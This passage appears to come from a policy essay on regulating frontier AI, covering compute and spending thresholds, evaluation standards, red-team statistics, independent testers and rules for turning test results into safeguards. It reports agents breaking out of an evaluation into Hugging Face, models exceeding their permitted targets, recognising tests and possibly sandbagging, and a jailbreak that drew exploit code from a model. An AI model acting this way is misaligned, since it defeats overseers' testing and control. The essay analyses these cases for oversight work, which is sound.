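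Many agents working together can do things that one copy of their model cannot. A hundred copies of a model trained with 10^25 operations still count as one model trained with that amount, because compute thresholds exclude the computation used to run a model. In the break-in at Hugging Face, hundreds of agents coordinated to get around security controls, according to a lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). McCandlish says reliance on the 10^26 threshold left the incident outside regulation, IT之家 reports. This claim is hard to check, since McCandlish also says Anthropic does not know its rivals' training figures.

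Letting one model work longer on each problem has a similar effect. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many frontier models at coding by working longer, though Ball and Ramakrishnan think it was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A capability test can account for these effects only if testers give the model as much time, and as many copies of itself, as a determined user would.

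### Models used only inside the company

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI about unreleased models. While testing them, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the US government, restricted access to the findings and withheld their methods. They say the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer post-quantum standards. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027.

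A review triggered by release would come too late to catch this risk. The public had no access to the models, but the companies already held knowledge that a thief or a dishonest employee could have taken. Models can also stay inside a company for months. According to 机器之心, Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, and the November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the company's best public model.

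The companies found the weaknesses by testing their models before release, and they say they reported them promptly. A framework should not discourage such tests, but it also should not depend on the next developer being as forthcoming.

The US process mostly reaches unreleased models late in development, since officials reportedly want to receive them when they are nearly ready to launch. California's rules cover a developer as soon as it starts training a frontier model, and the state receives periodic summaries of the catastrophic risks from using such models internally. But the state's definition of a frontier model excludes an efficient internal model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

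California may extend oversight to unreleased models. In November 2026 the state published recommendations for standards that would bind all AI companies, with independent testing during training, development and deployment (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). If "all" is meant literally, the standards would also cover many companies whose models pose no serious danger.

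### Regulating the company

Several of these cases become easier if the law covers the developer. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, for example, covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The rules would then apply to all of the developer's models, whether or not it released them and however it combined them. Nobody would have to decide when a fine-tuned version becomes a new model. The developer could instead report regularly on any major new capabilities it had found, and before any decision likely to increase its models' capabilities substantially.

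They compare AI developers to banks rather than drug makers, because developers keep changing their models and have to monitor them for new kinds of attack. Regulators can approve drugs one at a time because a drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory. But a failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe financial product risky overnight, so regulators supervise the bank itself.

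Some dangers do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might have one model that is skilled at acting on its own but lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a weaker model that has it. Together they could be dangerous even if each passed its tests. The cryptographic weaknesses are another example, since the companies now have to guard a research finding.

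A fixed spending threshold also goes out of date, but less harmfully than a fixed compute threshold, because it covers more companies as spending grows, whereas a compute threshold misses more models as training becomes more efficient. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Some of that presumably pays for serving customers, which the $1 billion threshold would not count. Still, a threshold that might have missed Anthropic in 2023 would now be far below its spending.

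One objection is that a company could divide its research among subsidiaries to keep each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one. An attempt to evade the rule would also probably be obvious, because so few companies are at the frontier.

The objection that dangerous capabilities will reach developers who spend much less is harder to answer. ARI points out that these capabilities spread through published research, open-weight releases and unauthorised distillation, which no single developer can control. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that company-level rules may be inadequate in that case and that they have no very good answer. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure more resilient, and they worry that strict limits on who may possess a powerful model would threaten personal liberty.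 The objection is stronger now than when they wrote in 2025, because an open-weight model has since matched Mythos 5 on several simulated networks.

If a framework covers whole companies, officials still have to decide which of their models to examine. An essay in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body under government supervision, whose rules would bind all frontier developers. Its staff could not test every version of every model, so they would still need some measure of capability to choose which ones to test.

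The best design probably combines a spending threshold, which would cover everything large developers build, with a capability threshold, which would cover dangerous models made by anyone else. The capability threshold would be much harder to apply, because officials may not know that a small company's model is dangerous until people are already using it. Compute would still be useful as an early sign that a developer is planning something large.

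## Evaluation standards

Any framework for frontier AI risk eventually requires someone to test models, however it determines which ones it covers. An evaluation can measure what a model can do, how well its safeguards stop people from using a dangerous ability, or how the model tends to behave when nobody is supervising it. A good result on one of these is little evidence of a good result on the others, since even a model that no outsider can misuse may do things its developer never asked for.

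### Capability, safeguards and behaviour

SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026. SecureBio measured the model's capability using versions with some or all of the biological safeguards switched off. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about laboratory work, the model scored about 61%, compared with 21.6% for human experts, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

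SecureBio also ran a practical test of how well an AI agent can get past the screening that DNA synthesis companies use to catch requests for dangerous sequences. With every biological safeguard removed, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 69.8%, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra.

The same task served as a test of safeguards. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and also uses separate classifiers to block them. Every version with the full production safeguards refused every request. But when SecureBio tested a version without the classifiers, the model refused only 2.1% of the time. Earlier models had refused every time. SecureBio reported the problem, and OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without the classifiers. Testing only the version with full safeguards would have missed this weakness, which would matter if someone found a jailbreak for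 the classifiers or if OpenAI turned them off for a trusted customer.

OpenAI developed its own behaviour test in response to the incident in which its models broke into Hugging Face. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether the model goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

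That is a large improvement if both models ran under the same conditions. But a model can learn to pass a particular kind of test without becoming more reliable elsewhere. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publishing it to explain which of the alignment tests the company had constructed after training. It also added that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

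### What a standard has to fix

Two honest testers can report very different results for the same model if they test different versions or safeguards. SecureBio, for example, reported refusal rates of both 2.1% and 100% for a model called GPT-6.2 Astra. A standard should therefore first require reports to identify the exact checkpoint and list the safeguards that were running.

Testers also need to agree on what software the model may use, how long it may work, and whether several copies may work together. Claude Sonnet did badly on Booz Allen's hacking tests by itself, but with attack software attached it did about as well as Mythos.

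Effort is harder to standardise because drawing out a capability takes skill. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from its models, while SecureBio kept control of its own methods. That seems sensible, since the developer knows the model best but a tester who relied only on its suggestions would share its blind spots. A standard could require testers to record the hours and computing power they used, and to keep going until further effort stops raising the score.

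The number of attempts matters more than most reports of test results suggest. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, a late checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three of ten. If both models had a true success rate of about 45%, luck alone would produce a gap at least that large about a quarter of the time. The institute would need about 42 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 60% and 30%. Long simulations are expensive, so ten attempts may be all a tester can afford, but that result is not enough to rank the models.

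Comparisons with people need just as much detail. A figure for human experts depends on who they were, how long they had and what they could look up. Even a fair comparison on written questions does not show how much a model would help someone in a laboratory. An uplift study addresses that more directly by comparing people who have the model with similar people who do not. CAISI asked for public comments on a draft guide to such studies in late November, in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the agency now uses where it used to write "AI".)

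Scores also depend on how testers count refusals and partial help. Suppose a model refuses 20 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the rest correctly. Its score is 50% if refusals count as wrong answers and 62.5% if the tester leaves them out. SecureBio left them out of its virology score, which is right for measuring what the model knows but overstates the help an ordinary user would get. In some of SecureBio's runs, the model helped partially, swapping the dangerous DNA sequence for a harmless one and then carrying on with the task. A strict scorer would count that as a failure of the safeguard, because the help might still apply to the dangerous sequence, while a lenient one might count it as a refusal.

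Finally, a score should be reported with a margin of error. On a test of 300 questions, a score of 61% has a 95% margin of about five and a half points either way, if the questions are a sample of all those the tester might have asked. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead of roughly three points over GPT-6 Astra in virology might therefore disappear on a fresh set of questions. The margin on the difference is somewhat smaller when both models answer the same questions, because an unusually hard question then affects both. In a NIST report on the statistics of benchmarks, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend using an explicit statistical model to estimate each question's difficulty and how much each source of variation contributes to the result.

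### What official bodies have specified

CAISI's guidance is voluntary, and its scope is narrower than the list above. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on tests that a computer can run and score by itself, and invited comments until 31 March 2026. The draft is meant to help produce valid, transparent and reproducible results. NIST admits that consistent practices are "only beginning to emerge".

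An international network of government testing institutes has worked on the same kind of test. The network, now known as NAAIMES, reached what NIST (2026) called a preliminary consensus by February and published a best-practice document in July (NAAIMES, 2026). The document does not cover how to build an evaluation, how to interpret the results, or attempts to break safeguards, and it mostly refers readers to other guides for tests of agents. The institutes therefore agree most about giving a model a fixed set of questions. SecureBio's screening task and OpenAI's test of overstepping fall largely outside that agreement.

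The EU's code of practice is broader. Its signatories promise valid, reproducible evaluations, with elicitation strong enough to match what a realistic attacker could manage. They also promise to use independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. But the code mostly states aims and leaves developers to choose the tests, the number of attempts and the margin of error. ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known international standard on AI, covers how an organisation manages its AI work and contains no test for a frontier model.

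Independent evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for outside assessments. SecureBio checked its work on GPT-6.2 Astra against AEF-1. A shared standard lets readers compare the conditions evaluators worked under, even when their tests differ.

Dangerous tests also need containment rules, since the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was evaluating a model. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) recommends ten measures, also voluntary, for anyone training or evaluating highly capable agents. These include watching for unexpected activity, shutting it down, verifying that the agents are contained before resuming, and notifying the government.

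### When every attack fails

Suppose testers try to break a safeguard 50 times and fail every time. They cannot conclude that it is unbreakable. If each attempt has a probability p of success, the chance of 50 failures in a row is (1 − p)^50. Testers who want 95% confidence look for the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^50 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.058

So the true success rate could still be almost 6%. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three, which puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n attempts with no successes. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The rule gives 6% for 50 attempts and 0.3% for 1,000.

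Although both figures look small, they matter when an attacker can try thousands of times. The table shows what would happen if the true rate were the highest rate consistent with the test results.

| Attacker's tries | After 50 failed tests (rate up to 6%) | After 1,000 failed tests (rate up to 0.3%) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 successes expected; 99.8% chance of at least one | 0.3 expected; 26% chance |
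| 1,000 | 60 expected; near certainty | 3 expected; 95% chance |
| 5,000 | 300 expected; near certainty | 15 expected; near certainty |

The true success rate may be much lower, even zero. But to be 95% confident that an attacker with 1,000 tries has no more than a 5% chance of success, testers would need about 58,000 attempts without a success. They would need software to make that many, because a team of experts could not do it by hand.

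The calculation also assumes that the testers' attempts resemble the attacker's and that each attempt is independent of the last. Real attackers learn from failure and tell one another what works. Repeating one prompt 1,000 times shows how the safeguard handles that prompt, but not how it would handle a better one posted online later. Once attackers have a better prompt, their success rate could jump from almost zero to almost 100%.

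Monitoring helps developers stop repeated attacks. Anthropic's new classifier for Fable blocked the technique from the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, which still allows up to ten successes in 1,000 tries. But the company might notice hundreds of blocked requests and close the account before many of those tries. A standard for hosted models should therefore measure how quickly the developer detects an attack, as well as how often a single attempt succeeds.

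The rule also applies to tests of behaviour. If OpenAI had run its overstepping test 50 times and got a result of 0%, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. A perfect success rate is similarly uncertain. GPT-6 Astra broke into the UK institute's hardest simulated network in all eleven of its completed runs, so at 95% confidence its true success rate could be as low as 76%. Even 76% would be alarming enough for most purposes, so a small test can show that a model has a dangerous ability much more easily than it can show that a safeguard is strong.

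### Models that recognise a test

More attempts will not help if a model behaves differently because it recognises the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of such awareness than GPT-6 Astra. In the commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this finding and infers that later models in the series will always know when they are being tested unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models is weak evidence for "always", but the increase is worrying.

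It is difficult to measure how often a model recognises that it is being tested. Forkast reports that the evaluator Apollo Research found GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being in an alignment test in 16% of samples, compared with 43% for a checkpoint of GPT-5.5. These percentages don't show whether Sol recognised fewer tests or recognised just as many and mentioned it less often.

Tests of behaviour are the most affected when a model knows it is being tested, because testers then learn little about how it behaves otherwise. Capability tests understate a model's ability if it deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz raises this possibility about GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results, some of which fell slightly, but his suspicion is general and he gives no evidence that it happened. In tests of safeguards, a model might refuse a suspected tester more readily than a real criminal.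 Classifiers should be less affected because they are separate systems.

Tests built from real conversations should be harder for a model to recognise than invented ones. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, had the new model write a new final reply in each, and labelled the results automatically. OpenAI cautions that users' habits change and that it cannot reconstruct every conversation faithfully. Ordinary traffic also contains few of the high-stakes situations needed to test for loss of control. Frontier models are meanwhile becoming harder to monitor, so evaluators cannot rely on monitoring to compensate when a model recognises a test.

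### Secret tests and leaked ones

A test also loses its value if its questions and answers reach a model's training data, because the model may then recall the answers rather than work them out. OpenAI avoided this in Bio-Probe, a test in which a model predicts whether an experiment will support a hypothesis. According to Turner (2026) in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, the company collected 21 results from seven academics who had not yet shared them publicly. Relying on unpublished results made the test very small, and it will be usable only until the academics publish.

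NIST has begun a programme that withholds its test data from models before evaluation, starting with models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*. SecureBio instead rewrote its virology test to make shortcuts harder. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the old and new versions, which is some evidence that the original score was genuine.

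Classifying a test, as officials are doing with the benchmark under Executive Order 14409, protects it against leaks but also prevents outside researchers from discovering errors, such as a scoring program that marks correct answers wrong. Officials could publish the method and release old tasks as they write new ones, so that outsiders could at least check the quality of last year's tasks. A second team with security clearance could repeat a sample of the current tests.

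### What fits into thirty days

SecureBio's testing of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much a prepared tester can do in under a month. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October and delivered preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI sent updated versions on 6 November, SecureBio finished its report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model to the public on 17 November. The process took 22 days and led OpenAI to repair a safeguard. But SecureBio had its tests ready beforehand, and it had only a week with the versions closest to launch.

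Thirty days is therefore a reasonable period for running existing tests, but it is far too short for developing a new one, since the UK institute's hardest simulated network took five months to design and build. A government review would run out of time if it started developing tests for a new danger only when a model arrived.

A review just before launch would also have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face incident. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives further reasons to start testing earlier. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company before launch, for example by tampering with its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors every internal use of the model. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to do the embedded work it recommends, but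 the timing of the incident supports testing earlier.

### Dangers that a hacking test leaves out

CAISI's testing programme covers chemistry and biology as well as cyberattacks, according to a March presentation by NIST (2026). The federal threshold for a covered model concerns only hacking. This difference might not have affected whether GPT-6.2 Astra was covered, since OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and a hacking test would presumably have flagged it. But that test would not have revealed that an early version helped with the DNA screening task when its classifiers were off. Officials need separate tests for each danger, even when one test is enough to show that a model should be examined.

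Loss of control is harder to measure. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Developers report results on alignment benchmarks, but training may have only taught the models to do well on those benchmarks. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" safety before the science can support it.

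This is a good reason not to write a pass mark for loss of control into law yet, but a framework should still cover the subject, because a rule can require developers to run such tests and disclose the methods and results while researchers argue about what the results mean. Biology tests are further along. They have human baselines and years of scores to compare, and a regulator could specify them in some detail now.

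### Who should test

Developers have the best access to their models but also the strongest motive to find them safe. METR's review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report shows why somebody else should check their findings. Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development, and cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) found the survey too small and its questions too coarse to show much. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR accepted the conclusion anyway, partly because of its own tests of the model, but judged that the evidence in the report did not establish it, a problem that a reviewer who looked only at the conclusion would have missed.

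Government testers have the advantages of classified knowledge and financial independence from the company. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that NIST set standards for frontier models and that government and third-party groups test the models continuously. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide suggested that tests involving biological or nuclear weapons may need national security expertise, while an independent evaluator might be better at judging whether agents deceive their operators or escape from test environments.

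The division makes sense for weapons, since an independent tester may not be allowed to know which details are dangerous. It makes less obvious sense for deception, because a government agency could hire the same experts and would not need the developer's goodwill to keep its access. But the most detailed work on loss of control currently comes from small independent groups.

To be independent, evaluators should have no equity in the developer they assess, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR took no payment for its autumn work at Anthropic, and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is taking none for a pilot at OpenAI. However, people move between developers and outside oversight. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how California should check developers' claims, lists Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar among its writers and Dean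 Ball among its advisers. Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic and Ball has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests that either favoured a future employer, but a field this small needs rules about such moves. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for outside assessors that include disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods.

Access is the part of evaluation that developers control most. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but the pilot programme appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* support this. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff may examine a few models, selected internal tests and records of earlier runs. OpenAI must approve the staff,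 decides whether to grant more access if they request it, and can ask for redactions. Transluce may say publicly what it requested and whether OpenAI refused.

The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Those may be the company's most capable models, and the public has no other way to learn about them. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive an unredacted report. That is better than nobody receiving one, but the committee belongs to the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

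Deeper access also creates a security risk, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target. Attackers stole a key from METR in March 2026 and used up a large amount of its credit for public models. In May, others probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes that the attackers obtained nothing sensitive but treated both incidents as near misses. Access is also not enough on its own. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

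### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The deepest outside examination of a frontier developer so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks, from August to late October. They held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on training, computing power and the scores of unreleased models.

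METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Scores on Anthropic's version of the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure was 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

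This is good practice in reporting uncertainty. A reader can see the main estimate, the statistical margin, and how much the estimate changes when the analyst makes different choices. That change is larger than the statistical margin.

Access to unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that with public models alone, one could still argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend. The internal models make that argument much harder to defend. Access also changed METR's view of one of Anthropic's risk assessments. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

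Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. That is a legitimate reason, and publishing the evidence might have worsened the danger METR was studying. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

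Readers still have to trust METR's judgement on evidence that METR says often had several plausible interpretations. A second expert might interpret the same data differently, but the redactions prevent other experts from seeing it. A government tester with suitable clearance could review the unredacted evidence and publish whether it agreed with METR, without revealing the details to Anthropic's rivals. This would currently require Anthropic's consent.

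## From a test result to a required safeguard

OpenAI has no obligation to act on SecureBio's virology score of 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra until somebody decides what such a score requires. The possible safeguards are fairly well known, and GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* covers filtering dangerous material out of the training data, further training to make the model safer, monitoring its use and controlling access. Developers use tests before release to choose among these safeguards and set the conditions of release. They or their regulators need a decision rule to get from a score to a safeguard, and the four main kinds of rule can lead to different decisions about the same model.

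### Four decision rules

Under a capability limit, a model that can do a stated dangerous thing must have a stated set of safeguards. Most developers' safety frameworks work roughly this way. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls the limits "enabling capability thresholds". A developer adds safeguards when a model has reached a threshold and could enable serious harm without them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. The drawback is that a model just above the limit needs the whole set of safeguards, while a model just below it needs nothing extra.

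A hazard scale has several levels, each requiring more safeguards than the one below. For example, a developer might have to monitor all use at level 2, check users' identities at level 3 and serve only named institutions at level 4.

A test of added risk, often called marginal risk, estimates how much a model changes the probability of some harm. If that probability is p₁ when people can use the model and p₀ when they can't, the added risk is p₁ − p₀. A chatbot that explains how to pick a lock adds little risk, because library books explain it too. The result depends heavily on what testers include in p₀, the baseline. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

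A safety case is a developer's structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model's risk is acceptable. British regulators have long required safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms. A case for a model with strong hacking skills might rest on three claims: classifiers block nearly all requests for help with attacks, monitoring catches people who keep trying, and what those people obtain before being caught is too little for a serious attack. If evidence refutes one claim, the developer has to repair the argument or stop relying on it.

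Safety cases suit new dangers because nobody has to list the right safeguards in advance. But the developer knows far more than the reviewer, who may miss a gap in a persuasive argument. At Google DeepMind the reviewer is the company's own governance body, according to *DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3 for AI Risks*, a summary of an earlier version of the framework.

Developers can combine the rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also has a separate step for deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

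### Nuclear categories and biosafety levels

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal with no named author, calls for the US government to write a hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would jointly set the levels and the safeguards for each. They would test the scale against real incidents and publish it within six months. Federal examiners based inside the companies would then check that each model's safeguards matched its risk.

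The proposal borrows from two existing scales. The Energy Department sorts nuclear facilities by whether an accident could cause harm only in the immediate area, across the site or beyond it. The four biosafety levels of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention run from an ordinary teaching laboratory to sealed rooms for viruses such as Ebola. Anthropic also borrowed from biosafety levels when it wrote its first safety framework in 2023. Unlike Anthropic's framework, the proposal would have the government define the levels, so that two companies could no longer rate the same danger differently.

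Parts of the analogy hold up well. Nuclear analysts first estimate what an accident would do if no safeguard worked, then decide which safeguards the facility needs. Fable 5 would get the same rating as Mythos 5 under that method, because they are the same underlying model. Biologists consider whether a vaccine or treatment exists when they classify a pathogen. Officials could similarly lower a model's cyber level once defenders had fixed the flaws it could find.

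The analogy is weakest on measurement. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, and its properties are well understood. Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there are no agreed methods for evaluating models' abilities in cyberattacks, weapons or loss of control. Models, unlike stored plutonium, can also become more dangerous when someone writes better software for them. An attack harness, for example, made Claude Sonnet far better at hacking. Officials would therefore have to re-rate models as the tools around them improved.

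The safeguards also differ. A high-security laboratory is designed to contain pathogens, while an AI company wants hundreds of millions of people to use its model. Laboratory rules are therefore a reasonable guide to protecting model weights or controlling internal use, but they offer little guidance on running a public service. A model can also be dangerous in biology but harmless in hacking, so it would need a separate level for each danger.

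Six months is probably enough time to describe the levels in plain words, but unlikely to be enough to build tests that reliably tell one level from the next.

### The Fable 5 jailbreak under each rule

In June, Amazon's researchers got Fable to produce an exploit demonstration by asking it to fix some code. Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, were just as capable of doing what it had unlocked. How much this reply matters depends on the rule for deciding when a test result requires a safeguard.

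Under a capability limit, Fable would need the full set of safeguards whatever other models could do, because it has the hacking abilities of Mythos, which officials regarded as the only model over their threshold. The jailbreak would then be a defect in a required safeguard, and Anthropic would have to repair it. Whether Anthropic also had to withdraw the model during the repair would depend on how strong the rule required the safeguard to be. A rule requiring classifiers with no known bypass would have taken Fable offline, along with most other covered models if Anthropic is right that nobody can yet prevent every jailbreak.

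On a hazard scale, the importance of the jailbreak would have depended on the safeguards required for Mythos-class hacking. If that level allowed access only to vetted organisations, Anthropic could not have released Fable to the public on 9 June, even with perfect classifiers. If it allowed public access with classifiers and monitoring, Anthropic would have had to fix the jailbreak, much as under a capability limit. Officials would have had to choose between these requirements when they wrote the scale, months before anyone at Amazon tried the model.

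If the test is added risk, Anthropic's reply nearly settles the matter for the output the researchers obtained. Other models could produce the same exploit demonstration, so an attacker gained almost nothing by jailbreaking Fable to get it. But officials were in effect assessing the risk from the model behind that output, because they worried about what else the method might unlock. If a variation on the same request could draw out abilities that only Mythos had, the added risk in June was large.

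Whether a safety case survived the Amazon report would depend on what Anthropic had claimed before launch. If it had claimed that ordinary coding requests would not produce exploits, the report would have refuted that, and Anthropic would have had to suspend the model or write a better argument. If it had claimed only that no single jailbreak would unlock a wide range of hacking, and that monitoring would catch repeated attempts, the case would have survived. The second claim is closer to what Anthropic said after the shutdown. A regulator would want it in writing before launch, because a company could otherwise choose a claim that fits the evidence afterwards.

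The same facts could therefore have led to a repair, a ban on public access, no action, or a request for a new argument. None of the rules clearly supports the government's decision to restrict both models worldwide, including the version that Anthropic had given only to selected partners. A capability limit with a very strict safeguard requirement comes closest to supporting it, but only for Fable.

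Developers have since tried to grade jailbreaks themselves. When Fable returned, Anthropic published a draft severity framework that it had worked on with its Glasswing partners. In November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, which security teams use to rank software flaws. The proposed system grades a jailbreak on how much capability it adds, how broad it is and how easily people can use it (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*).

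Such a grade would have helped in June. The Amazon bypass was narrow and its opening request was easy to copy, though the researchers needed several manual steps to get working test scripts. The two sides would still have argued about how much capability the bypass added, because that grade measures added risk, which requires a baseline.

Each grade also needs a consequence. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave complains that developers listen to reports but dispute their severity, set their own timetables for repairs and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave has seen this firsthand as the leader of FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of these developers. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) wants the government to have intermediate options too. One possibility is to require developers to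 repair a minor jailbreak within weeks, switch off the affected feature within a day for a serious one, and withdraw the model only for a severe one.

### How each release raises the baseline

A test of added risk can let the total risk grow over several releases even if every model passes. Suppose that 10% of novices can complete some dangerous task without AI, and that a model passes if it raises this figure by no more than five percentage points. The first model raises it to 14% and passes. Because that model is now available, testers compare the next one with 14%. The second model raises the figure to 18%, only four points more, and also passes. After ten such releases, half of all novices can do the task. If testers had kept the original baseline of 10%, the second model would have failed.

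The flaw also means that one company's weak safeguards can reduce the safeguards required of all its rivals. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a Government Accountability Office test in which investigators pretended to be planning attacks. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all gave them usable plans for bombing a target and for attacking the power grid, each in less than 12 hours. If jailbroken models count as available, the developer of any one of the four could argue that its model adds nothing to what the other three already provide.

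Lawmakers can prevent this by leaving AI out of the baseline. The July text of a House bill, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines a catastrophic risk partly by whether a model would materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It exempts information only if the public can already get it "from a source other than a foundation model", so a developer could cite a textbook but not a competitor's chatbot. OpenAI's biology baseline, the tools of 2021, has a similar effect.

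However, a regulator that looked only at a fixed baseline would keep restrictions that no longer do much good. In May the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put China's AI industry seven to eight months behind the American frontier in *After Mythos: A National Security Playbook for Frontier AI*, and by late November an open-weight Chinese model matched Mythos 5 on several simulated networks. Once anyone can download an ability, restricting an American model that has it protects hardly anyone and deprives defenders of a tool.

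A framework could use both baselines, each for a different decision. Officials would compare a model with a world without AI to decide whether it is dangerous, and with the models now available to decide whether a restriction would still do any good. They could then lift an ineffective restriction without declaring the model safe, and its developer would still have to monitor for misuse and report it.

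### Two decisions by OpenAI

OpenAI has applied its own rules to hard cases twice in 2026, with very different results. In February it rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the rating also required safeguards against deception, sabotage or other misbehaviour by the model itself, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that its framework required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods, and that it did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex could. Fortune reported both positions that month.

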